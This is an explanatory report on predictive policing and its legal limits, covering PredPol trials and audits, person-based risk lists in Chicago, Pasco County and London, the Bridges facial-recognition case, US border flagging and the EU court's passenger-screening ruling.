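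For its report *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated policing in an invented city. It varied how much crime residents reported, how easily police could observe it, where patrols started and where crime really happened, then let the software redirect the patrols. FRA concluded that biased records can send police to one area, and that the bias grows because police then detect crime mainly there. It cautioned, in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that a simple simulation "cannot reflect reality and all its complexities", but still recommends that users assess such algorithms before deployment and regularly afterwards.

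A police force that gives up prediction software usually relies on hot-spot policing, which means mapping past crimes and patrolling where they are densest. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot policing in 300-day simulations based on Baltimore's crime records. They ran eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime.

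But its advantage shrank over time. Patrols became less evenly spread in all eight settings under PredPol, but in only three under a hot-spot map based on a long crime history. The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes.

The Baltimore study weakens the claim that prediction software is always worse than the older method. It provides little evidence about bias in the records, because it treats the police database as a complete list of crimes. It also assumes that patrols do not deter crime, although PredPol's purpose was to deter it.

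### What happened on real streets

In simulations, officers go where the software sends them, but real officers often did not. The best evidence of what happened when officers had reason to follow the software comes from Los Angeles, where three police divisions took part in a randomised trial from November 2011 to January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose twenty boxes, and officers received one of the two maps at random. They did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had drawn it.

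Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined the arrests. Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler were among PredPol's founders. The table shows their combined figures for the three divisions, adjusted for an uneven number of days in one of them.

| In the boxes | Analyst's map | PredPol's map |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
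| Arrests | 169 | 326 |
| Arrests of Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Arrests of Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| Arrests of white people | 20 | 32 |

PredPol's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but also more than twice as much crime. Across whole divisions, total arrests did not rise significantly. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly in the boxes or across the divisions. The Black share of arrests in the boxes was 56% with PredPol and 49% with the analysts, a gap that could be due to chance. With so few arrests, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

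The trial compared two ways of choosing boxes, so it cannot show that either was unbiased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. Each division took part for only five to eight months, too short to show how years of relying on the software would affect the records. The software also forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims tend to report. The researchers say pessimism may be justified if a force uses the software for offences that depend on officers' discretion.

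The trial gave encouraging but weak evidence that the algorithm reduced crime. At average patrol times, recorded crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the first fall was statistically significant, and the difference between the two was not. The city's police inspector general found in the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) that targeted crime had generally fallen as police presence rose, but warned against strong conclusions because so much else affects crime. Officers usually spent little time in the boxes and seldom initiated any action there. Many recorded visits were by cars that were passing through or out of service.

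The Markup analysed much more data but ran no experiment. With the technology site Gizmodo, it found PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In 32 of the 38, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted ones had a higher proportion of white residents. Poor households also lived disproportionately in the most-targeted neighbourhoods. In Jacksonville, Texas, one area with 1,810 residents received 12,187 predictions in under two years, which the company attributed to the police there setting up too many shifts.

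The neighbourhoods were much larger than PredPol's boxes, so the analysis counted some forecasts for car parks as targeting the people who lived nearby. A block-level analysis of 135 areas with stable populations found that, in two-thirds of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block in the same area. MacDonald did not deny the pattern, but said that people in these places reported more crime and that the software had no information about race.

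The data do not show whether a feedback loop was operating. Arrests were more common in the most-targeted neighbourhoods, but The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests from week to week. Nearly every force refused to say when officers had visited the predicted boxes. The forecasts matched existing patterns of policing. A feedback loop would produce that match, but so would software that learned from police records while officers ignored its predictions.

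Officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, seem to have ignored PredPol's forecasts. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts for the city with crime reports, leaving out the few boxes that officers had visited. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. A low rate is partly unavoidable with boxes this small, and it is fairer to compare PredPol's boxes with those an analyst would have picked, a test on which it did well in Los Angeles. But Plainfield got about 80 forecasts a day and never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day, so most forecasts were bound to be wrong. Officers who followed them would have spent nearly all of that patrol time in places where no predicted crime was reported.

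### The legal gap

PredPol did not make decisions about individual people, so most rules on automated decisions do not apply to it. FRA concludes that the Law Enforcement Directive may not cover place-based prediction at all, because the forecasts usually contain aggregate statistics and no personal data. The Dutch police make the same argument about CAS. Even if the Directive applies, FRA thinks its Article 11 prohibition probably does not, because a person normally decides where to send patrols. The EU AI Act's ban on some crime prediction does not cover purely place-based systems.

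Humans kept some control, since commanders could ignore the boxes and many did. But a PredPol report was a single-page map with addresses, and it did not show whether a box reflected residents' calls or earlier police activity. For residents, the important decision comes later, when an officer stops someone in the box. Because the officer makes that decision in person, it can satisfy every rule on automation even if the forecast is the only reason the officer was there.

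In the United States, a person stopped by police can challenge the stop. Police need reasonable suspicion, and the Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that presence in a high-crime area is not enough on its own, though it can count alongside other facts. A forecast could therefore help justify a stop even if no one had tested its accuracy. No trial court seems to have considered this. The Markup asked national associations of defence lawyers and prosecutors, and neither could recall a trial that followed from an algorithmic crime prediction.

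Discrimination law applies more widely, because it covers police practices whether or not they involve personal data. According to FRA, a forecast that used the ethnic make-up of a district would be direct discrimination, and one that used only crime records but sent police disproportionately to minority districts could be indirect discrimination. European courts have no fixed threshold for the size of the disparity, but figures like The Markup's could be enough to require a police force to justify its practice. Too little policing can also violate rights. The European Court of Human Rights has found states in breach for failing to protect women from domestic violence, so a force could also face a claim if its forecasts led it to neglect districts with few crime reports.

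A force defending PredPol in Europe would have trouble with the necessity step. In 2018 a team led by one of the company's founders estimated that, if Indianapolis had used the algorithm, Latino residents would have experienced two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team also found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts less accurate, though perhaps still better than human ones. PredPol did not adopt the change, and MacDonald told The Markup that it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. A court would have to weigh that serious reason against the burden on residents. But the company did not send the study to its police customers, and a force would find it hard to justify rejecting an alternative it did not know about.

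In the United States, the same study would probably not be enough to win a case, because a claimant has to prove a discriminatory purpose. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), knowing that a policy will harm a group is not the same as adopting it for that reason.

### Why Los Angeles dropped it

Police Chief Michel Moore ended the Los Angeles Police Department's use of PredPol in April 2020, with immediate effect, though the law did not force him to. Residents' groups had campaigned against the department's data-driven programmes, and a critical report by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in May 2018 had helped prompt the inspector general's review. Moore's memo, which BuzzFeed News reported, cited the city's financial crisis during the COVID-19 pandemic, not the activists' concerns. After eight years of use, the department still could not measure the software's effect on crime,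 as MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* pointed out, and this probably weakened the case for paying for it.

Other forces quietly stopped using the software. Of the 13 agencies that replied to The Markup in 2021, 11 had dropped it. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool", while a sergeant in Decatur, Georgia, said it helped the department use its patrols more efficiently. When Geolitica closed, SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code.

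### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, argue that place-based prediction could be unfair even if the crime records were perfect and no feedback loop existed. They compare it with a system of evenly spread cameras that sends police to crimes in progress. Both would send more officers to poor minority neighbourhoods if those had more crime. But camera footage would still be good evidence of a crime in a just society, whereas in many places past crime predicts future crime only because segregation, poor schools and a lack of investment have concentrated it there.

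Evidence passes their test if it would keep its value had those injustices never happened. If it fails, the authorities should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens such as extra patrols. Evidence of crime at a busy railway station passes, since crowds attract thieves in any society, and so does evidence of a run of break-ins on one block over several nights. Loi and colleagues nevertheless name PredPol as a system that fails.

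PredPol's formula suggests a more mixed result. The aftershock term captures the kind of short-term repetition that they accept, while the background rate *μ* is the part most likely to reflect long-standing disadvantage. A version that ranked boxes only by recent repeats would come much closer to passing the test. But the test is hard to apply with confidence, because it depends on guessing what crime would look like in a society that has never existed, and no court uses it. Residents who want more police on their street may also not care what causes the crime there.

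Loi and colleagues partly answer that last objection by distinguishing measures that burden residents from measures that help them. If injustice explains why crime clusters somewhere, that is an extra reason to use the data for street lighting or community mediation. Newark, New Jersey, did something similar with risk terrain modelling, a different method that compares crime with land use. The analysis showed that many aggravated assaults happened around vacant lots. According to The Markup, a housing organisation used the results to choose sites for affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces.

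## Police lists of people expected to offend: Chicago, Pasco County and London

Police in Chicago, Pasco County (Florida) and London kept lists of named people they expected to commit or suffer crime, whereas PredPol marked places and left officers to decide whom to stop there. People could be listed without a conviction, and they usually were not told and had no way to appeal. All three forces have since given up their lists.

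### The argument for a short list

Police have a serious argument for concentrating on a few people. According to the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018), about 6% of criminals commit 60% of crime. The manual also roughly estimates that, of every 1,000 crimes, police record 429 and make an arrest or refer a suspect to prosecutors in 99, and courts lock up four offenders. The sheriff's office reasoned that if the system can deal with only four people, police should choose them carefully.

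*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) cites a review that found focused deterrence promising. In this method, police warn a small group of active offenders that further violence will bring a swift response, and often offer help to those who want to stop. But in the programmes reviewed, police and local groups had picked the offenders without an algorithm.

In the year after Chicago drew up its first list, three of the 426 people on it were murdered, a rate of 0.7%, compared with about 0.003% among residents with no criminal record. The list therefore identified people in far greater danger than average, but almost none of them were killed, and 402 of the city's 405 murder victims were not on it.

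### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police department used federal grants to have the Illinois Institute of Technology build its model. The first version used only arrest and murder records. If the police had arrested a man with someone who was later murdered, he had a first-degree link to that victim. If they had arrested him with someone who had been arrested with a later victim, he had a second-degree link. The formula counted a person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated his risk of being murdered.

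In March 2013 a police unit reviewed the results, changed some of the names and sent the list to district commanders. Of the 426 people on it, 96% were male and 77% were Black, in a city where about a third of residents are Black. The 17,754 people with at least one link to a murder victim were also 77% Black. The formula therefore reproduced the racial make-up of the records it used, and arrest records depend partly on where police make arrests.

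Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In interviews with Saunders and colleagues, seven of the 22 districts reported sending officers to find the people listed, ten told officers to approach them if they came across them, and five did some of both. Only one district offered formal notification, in which the commander and someone from a charity visited people to warn them of their risk. Such visits could be dangerous. The Verge reported in 2021 that police visits led neighbours of Robert McDaniel, a listed man with no record of violence, to think he was an informer, and that he was later shot twice.

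Saunders and colleagues, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the first year. The police would not let them choose at random who went on the list. They therefore gave extra weight to unlisted people who resembled the listed ones in age, arrests, links and risk score, and compared the two groups. They found that:

- listed people were no less likely to be shot or murdered;
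- the city's murder rate was already falling before the list appeared, and the list did not speed up the fall;
- the odds of some recorded contact with the police were 39% higher for listed people;
- the odds of arrest for a shooting were 2.88 times as high for listed people.

The last result is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, so its size is very uncertain. The police explanation for it matters more. They told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. At least one of the nine arrests fits that account, because it was for a shooting that happened before the list existed. The practice may have solved some crimes, but it also turned a list of likely victims into a list of suspects, so an unlisted person who committed the same crime was less likely to be caught than a listed one.

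The list then grew, and later versions scored people on age at latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, experience as a victim of shooting or assault, and the trend in their involvement in crime. The fifth version also counted drug arrests and gang affiliation. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. Anyone arrested in a four-year window got a score, however minor the alleged offence, but gunshot victims who had never been arrested did not. In 2017 Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of the city's Black men under 30 had a score. ABC7 Chicago reported that the department considered the 1,400 people at the top of the list most at risk of involvement in shootings or murders.

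The inspector general began the review while the model was in use and published the results in January 2020, less than three months after the department shut it down. Scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, so someone who stayed out of trouble for those two years kept the same score. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's date of death. One commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the database recorded 16% as confirmed members. Every officer could see the scores, and from March 2015 officers included them in arrest reports. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received scores.

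A score could also help put someone in a programme of home visits, after which prosecutors might bring harsher charges at the next arrest, even if the person had never been convicted. The inspector general recommended that future models treat arrests and convictions differently.

The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, as its federal money ran out. It had never obtained the model from the institute and had no plan to run it alone. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said the department should never have used databases that disproportionately covered people of colour and that a study had shown to be ineffective. No court ruled on the list. A Black resident who sued would have had to prove a discriminatory purpose, and the model did not use race.

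### Pasco County's points and home visits

Pasco County's sheriff, Chris Nocco, took office in 2011 promising to stop crime before it happened. His office scored people with a method simple enough to do by hand. Anyone with at least two recent arrests for certain offences, chiefly burglary, car theft and violent crime, was eligible for a score based on the previous three years of the county's records.

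| Entry in the sheriff's records | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime with a firearm, or for homicide, racketeering or human trafficking | 5 |
| Arrest for another violent crime, or for burglary or car theft with a gun or aggravating circumstances | 4 |
| Arrest for burglary or car theft | 3 |
| Arrest for grand theft, most drug offences or less serious violence | 2 |
| Any other arrest | 1 |
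| Suspicion, without arrest, of an offence in the first four rows | Half the points |

A hypothetical 15-year-old boy with two arrests for burglary (6 points), one for possessing a little marijuana (1 point), and two car thefts in which deputies only suspected him (3 points) would have 10 points. A gang label would add 10%, for a total of 11. A man arrested once for armed robbery would have 5 points and would not qualify for the list. The sheriff's office intended this, because it was looking for people who kept reoffending. But the boy's points would stay the same even if prosecutors dropped every charge. Missed court dates also raised a score, as did appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim.

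Analysts reviewed the highest scores by hand and chose 100 "prolific offenders". Deputies had to see each of these people face to face at least once a quarter and follow a zero-tolerance arrest policy for any crime the person committed. A separate formula used school, police and child-welfare records to identify "at-risk youth". A single D grade put a pupil "at risk" on course performance, and having been the victim of a personal crime also counted as a risk factor.

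In *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation, McGrory and Bedi (2020) found that the Pasco County Sheriff's Office had listed almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18, and had made more than 12,500 checks. Rio Wojtecki, 15, had been arrested once, for stealing motorised bicycles from carports. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020, although he already had a probation officer. They fined the mother of another teenager $2,500 for keeping five chickens. When a listed boy and his friend refused to come out of a house, deputies arrested the boy's father, Robert Jones, on charges that prosecutors later dropped.

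Some parents welcomed the visits, and many conversations on body-camera video were polite. But people in 18 of the 21 families who spoke to the journalists found the tactics unhelpful or unbearable. The sheriff's policies cited criminologist David Kennedy's work on focused deterrence, but Kennedy called the programme "the intersection of junk science and bad policing".

The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in property crime. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest neighbouring police areas, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office replied that its neighbours used similar methods, so the regional fall was evidence that the programme worked. This argument would be stronger if the neighbours had run comparable programmes, but Hillsborough County's sheriff said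 only that deputies identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them.

Race does not explain the harm in Pasco, an overwhelmingly white county where the journalists found no sign that the programme singled out people by race. Four residents, including Jones, sued in March 2021 with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. They relied instead on their rights to due process, family life and protection from unreasonable searches. American law allows a claim against a sheriff's office only if a policy or custom caused the violation, so one deputy's misconduct would not be enough.

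In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024) that the Pasco County sheriff's office's written policies were not unconstitutional on their face. It left for trial whether the visits went too far, whether they interfered with family life, and whether the office had given people proper notice. The court also noted that in January 2023 the office had started a new programme for "focused offenders", which had no objective scoring and still allowed checks, though not random ones.

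The parties settled that December, just before the trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) records that visits to the plaintiffs' homes, some at night, exceeded the public's licence to knock on a door, "directly and substantially interfered" with family relationships, and interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty. The plaintiffs received $105,000. The sheriff promised never to return to a substantially similar programme, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

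The same document states that the sheriff denies liability. In *Case Closed*, Wilson (2024) announced the result for the Institute for Justice as an admission of three constitutional violations. That slightly overstates the document, since the sheriff accepted the facts that would amount to violations but not the legal conclusion. In the emails that the lawyers obtained, one deputy described the goal as getting people "to move away or go to prison". The sheriff's office said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" in a statement to Reason (*Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024).

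### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the previous summer's riots. Officers nominated people as gang members based on intelligence from more than one source, which could include social media posts. Software then calculated a harm score for each person from records of violence and weapons, and the score put them in a red, amber or green band.

Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) reported that 3,806 people were on the matrix in October 2017. Black people made up 78% of them, compared with 13% of London's population and 27% of those the police held responsible for serious youth violence. In Chicago, the Black share of the list was about the same as the Black share of the arrested people it was drawn from, but in London it was far higher than in the Met's own data on violence. Gang violence and youth violence are different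 categories, so the 78% and 27% need not match exactly, but a gap this wide called for an explanation. About 40% of those listed had a harm score of zero, meaning that the police had no recent record linking them to violence.

The Met shared the matrix with councils, housing associations, schools and job centres. Amnesty described a family who received a letter, more than a year after their son's death, threatening eviction unless he gave up gang activity.

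The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, issued an enforcement notice to the Met in November 2018. It found that the matrix did not clearly distinguish victims from offenders, that the Met shared data wholesale with outside bodies, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people already removed from the matrix. The Met could not produce an equality impact assessment to show that it had considered discrimination. The ICO gave the Met six months to comply. It later fined Newham council £145,000 after an employee emailed an unredacted version of the matrix containing the details of 203 people, which later appeared on Snapchat.

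A review for the Mayor of London, published a month after the notice, found that people on the matrix offended less and suffered less violence after police added them. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since police tend to add people when their records are at their worst. The review also found that young Black men were over-represented relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims.

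Awate Suleiman, a musician who feared he was on the matrix, and the campaign group UNJUST took the Met to court with the help of Liberty, a human rights organisation. In November 2022, shortly before the hearing, the Met conceded that its operation of the matrix had been unlawful because it breached the right to private life. It agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it considered low-risk. Because the Met conceded, no judge decided the discrimination claim. In February 2024 the Met replaced the matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which it says identifies people by the violence they commit rather than by gang membership.

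### Why officers' discretion did not protect people

Human beings made decisions at every stage of all three programmes.

| Stage | Chicago | Pasco County | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | A police unit adjusted the formula's results | Analysts chose 100 names from the highest scores | Officers nominated people, and software then scored them |
| Visiting | District commanders decided, with little guidance | Deputies visited, and supervisors counted the visits | Local officers decided, often with councils and other agencies |
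| Stopping, fining or arresting | Individual officers, who could look up the score | Deputies, under a zero-tolerance policy | Individual officers |

Rio Wojtecki's case shows how dividing the work between analysts and deputies left no one responsible for keeping him on the list. The deputies who came to his door acknowledged more than once that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking on him because he was a target. They could choose what to say to him, but they could not take him off the list, and the analysts who could did not have to meet him.

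Discretion also tended to work against the people listed. Former Pasco supervisors described pressure to report the number of checks at the end of each shift, and one said that deputies who made too few could lose special assignments. Nobody described a reward for recommending that a name be removed. A former corporal said that his team measured the grass outside the homes of people who would not cooperate. Any resulting fine was a human decision, and a deputy could usually point to a real breach of the county code.

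The problem in Chicago was that both the police and the people they scored lacked information. A commander who believes that nearly everyone with a score is in a gang has the authority to ignore the score but no reason to. People seldom knew what was on file about them, so they could not supply facts that might have changed an officer's mind.

The rules on automated decisions fit these police lists poorly. Even the UK's statutory definition, which depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in taking a decision, is written for cases with an identifiable decision that someone can review. A list leads instead to hundreds of small decisions. A single police visit hardly counts as a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, although 21 visits may change a family's life.

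### Bridges and the equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 also requires British public bodies to have "due regard", in everything they do, to the need to eliminate discrimination. The leading case on what this means for police software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to facial recognition cameras that had scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared people's faces with a police watchlist.

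The Court of Appeal found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with private life had no adequate legal basis. It found the force's data protection assessment deficient because the assessment wrongly assumed that the right to private life was not breached. It also found that the force had not met the equality duty, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex.

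The duty requires a police force to take reasonable steps to find out what it does not know about a system's effects, before using it and for as long as it is in use. Bridges therefore did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the force could not pass its own duty on to a supplier. A Wisconsin court had accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS formula four years earlier.

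South Wales Police also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone approached a member of the public. The court did not accept this as an answer, since people also misidentify faces, and checking individual matches does not show whether the software errs more often for one group. The same reasoning would apply to a list, because an officer who reviews each name carefully still cannot see from one file whether Black people score higher than white people who pose the same risk.

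The equality duty has produced some evidence. The National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition for the Met and South Wales Police, and reported in 2023 that error rates did not differ significantly by ethnicity at the setting the forces used, but that false matches were more common for Black people at lower settings. A force can now defend its choice of setting, and critics can check that the force keeps to it. But a force that conscientiously studies a disparity and decides to carry on may have met the duty. Anyone who wants to stop the practice then has to bring a separate claim of indirect discrimination.

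### Flagging drivers at the US border and beyond

In the United States, the newest version of the practice works without a standing list of offenders. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Border Patrol was using software to search licence-plate camera records for vehicles with suspicious travel patterns, which officers then pulled over. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. It also describes a woman on a road trip across several states who was told by an officer that her driving pattern had been flagged.

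In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that the Border Patrol also runs "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which look at people's financial activity. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, the teams were exposed by the case of Kyle Olson, whom local police in Montana stopped, ostensibly because something obscured his licence plate, and charged with drunk driving. A document disclosed in his case showed that a Border Patrol agent had prompted the stop after seeing financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The document describes an agent reviewing databases, so it is unclear how much of the analysis was automated.

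The Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a traffic stop is lawful, whatever the officer's real motive, if the officer has good grounds to believe that the driver has broken a traffic law. Prosecutors can therefore defend these stops by citing the licence plate, without mentioning the prediction. Olson found out only because he was charged and received the document. A driver whom officers search and let go is unlikely to learn why, and nobody outside the agency can calculate how often the flags are wrong or whom they affect most.

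### Britain's prediction projects since 2025

In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents on a British government study first called the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice was working with the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and the Met to see whether more data could improve assessments of who might kill. The documents covered data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people and listed markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which officials expected to have significant predictive power. Statewatch said the data included people with no convictions, but the ministry said it used only the records of people with at least one conviction and that the project was for research only.

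Chicago's problem with its first list would be worse in England and Wales, which have fewer than 600 homicides a year. Almost everyone such a model put in its highest band would never kill anyone. That might be acceptable if a high score led only to an offer of support, but much less so if it led to surveillance or longer imprisonment. Using health data would also make any operational version harder to justify legally.

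Ministers have promoted place-based prediction more openly. In August 2025 the government announced a £4 million competition to build a crime map of England and Wales, with a target date of 2030, that would use AI to forecast where knife crime and antisocial behaviour were likely. Its January 2026 white paper on police reform promised a national centre for AI in policing and a public registry of the tools that forces use. A registry would be a real change because forces do not have to comply with the government's existing transparency standard, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) found that only two records from police forces had appeared under it by 2025.

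Jorgensen and colleagues also asked 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to rate 13 uses of AI in mixed groups. All four groups that rated the prediction of individual offending judged the risk unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself more than to how forces carry it out. The three groups that rated the mapping of crime hot spots would allow it with rigorous checks. Three of the five groups that rated the prediction of who will become a victim would allow it under conditions, and two were against it. Although half the participants worked for the police, they were not typical of the police or the public, because the organisers had recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities.

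## Airline passenger screening and credit scores at the EU Court of Justice

In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal did not accept that having an officer check every match dealt with possible bias. Two years later, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld a far larger system, for screening air passengers, largely because officials check every match. A Belgian human rights group had brought the case against Belgium's passenger data law. The judgment sets out in unusual detail what human review in policing must involve. Two later rulings, on credit scores, deal with cases where a person signs the decision but the score has already settled it.

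### How the screening works

Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a national office, the passenger information unit, 24 to 48 hours before a flight into or out of the EU. The data include the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. To find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, the unit's software checks the bookings against police databases and against risk criteria that officials have set in advance. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), an article from the University of Groningen, gives examples of such criteria, such as a travel agency or credit card that traffickers use, an inconvenient route, or baggage that does not fit the itinerary.

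When the software reports a hit, an official in the unit must review that passenger individually. The unit passes the hit to the police or another authority only if the official thinks it deserves further examination, and that authority then decides whether to act. The Court held that this screening falls under the PNR Directive and the Law Enforcement Directive, while the GDPR covers the airlines' collection and transfer of the data. The PNR Directive has its own ban on decisions that seriously affect someone "only by reason of the automated processing" of passenger data.

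### Why the Court relied on the reviewers

Most of the software's hits are wrong. European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, which the Court cited, showed that officials rejected at least five in six of the people it identified. The Groningen article reports that 99.7% of hits were false in Germany and only 0.1% were correct in Austria. Countries may count hits differently, which could explain part of the gap between these figures and the Commission's.

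When few passengers are involved in serious crime, a high share of false hits is almost inevitable. Suppose 100 of every million passengers are involved in serious crime, and the software flags 80 of them. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other passengers, that is about 1,000 innocent people, so about 93% of its hits are wrong.

The Court accepted that the screening seriously interferes with privacy because it covers everyone on a flight, including people under no suspicion. Such a measure must suit its aim and go no further than strictly necessary. Software whose hits are wrong five times in six is hard to justify under even the first requirement on its own. The Court noted that the system had found some passengers who did present a risk, and held that its suitability "essentially depends" on officials weeding out the false hits. The screening would therefore be unlawful without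 effective human review.

The Court had reason to look for such a condition because it prefers readings that keep EU legislation valid. It therefore upheld the Directive but read strict limits into it. States may not screen every flight within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat, and units may compare bookings only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert.

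EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* argues that the five-in-six rate of false hits was ample evidence that the automated analysis fails the necessity test. EDRi goes too far in treating the whole system as crime prediction, since matching passengers against a list of wanted people is a lookup, and the Commission's figure combines those matches with predictive hits. EDRi fairly complains that the Court set no standard of precision. On the Court's reasoning, a system with 99.7% false hits could pass as easily as one with 83%, provided the reviewers did their job.

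### Software that reviewers can understand

Reviewers can do that job only if they can tell why the software flagged someone. The Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and in paragraph 194 the CJEU held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that such technology might be too opaque for anyone to understand why a program had produced a hit, which would leave the reviewer with nothing to check. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter, because nobody can show that a result is discriminatory without knowing what produced it.

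Lawyers describe the reach of this bar differently. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* treats it as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, while the Groningen article reads it as requiring human intervention when such systems modify the criteria. The Court's wording would probably allow an analyst to use machine learning to find a pattern in old cases, decide that it made sense and adopt it as a fixed criterion. The objection about opacity would still apply if the pattern were too complicated for the analyst to explain. It would also apply to a fixed formula like that of COMPAS, which nobody outside the company can inspect.

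Before any court case, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue, but the Court did not give them a right to see the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. The legal scholar Evelien Brouwer, in Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), welcomes these rights but asks how someone barred from a flight could judge the chances of a case without knowing the criteria. To use these rights, passengers also have to know that software was involved, and many do not.

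### Criteria that do not discriminate

The PNR Directive prohibits criteria based on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or belief, trade union membership, health, sexual life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex or age. The Court read the prohibition as covering indirect discrimination too, so even a neutrally worded criterion must not put people with the listed characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Taken literally, this is stricter than the usual European test, because it does not let the state justify the disadvantage.

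Officials may instead use how passengers book and travel. The criteria must target people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect and take account of circumstances that count for and against a passenger. Units must also review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false hits.

Units will find it hard to check whether they have complied. They may not process booking data that reveal ethnic origin or religion, so they cannot simply count how many people from each group a criterion selects. Names, addresses and travel dates around religious holidays can act as proxies for these traits, and the Groningen article points out that the records would be useless for screening without such details. A separate statistical study could measure the effect, but the Court left the method to the member states.

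### Can the reviewers do what the Court expects?

The judgment makes four main demands on the review:

- Each state must lay down clear and precise rules for it, with objective criteria for judging whether a hit is genuine and whether the processing was discriminatory.
- The unit must document the screening, including the individual reviews, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The unit must not pass on a hit if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or if officials have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
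- The authorities that receive a hit must, where the two conflict, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the machine's.

The last of these goes further than the ICO's draft guidance in Britain, which requires reviewers to be able to change the outcome. Under the Court's rule, police may not fall back on the software's result once a reviewer has rejected it. The Court also required states to give the units enough staff and equipment, which matters because false hits add considerably to their workload.

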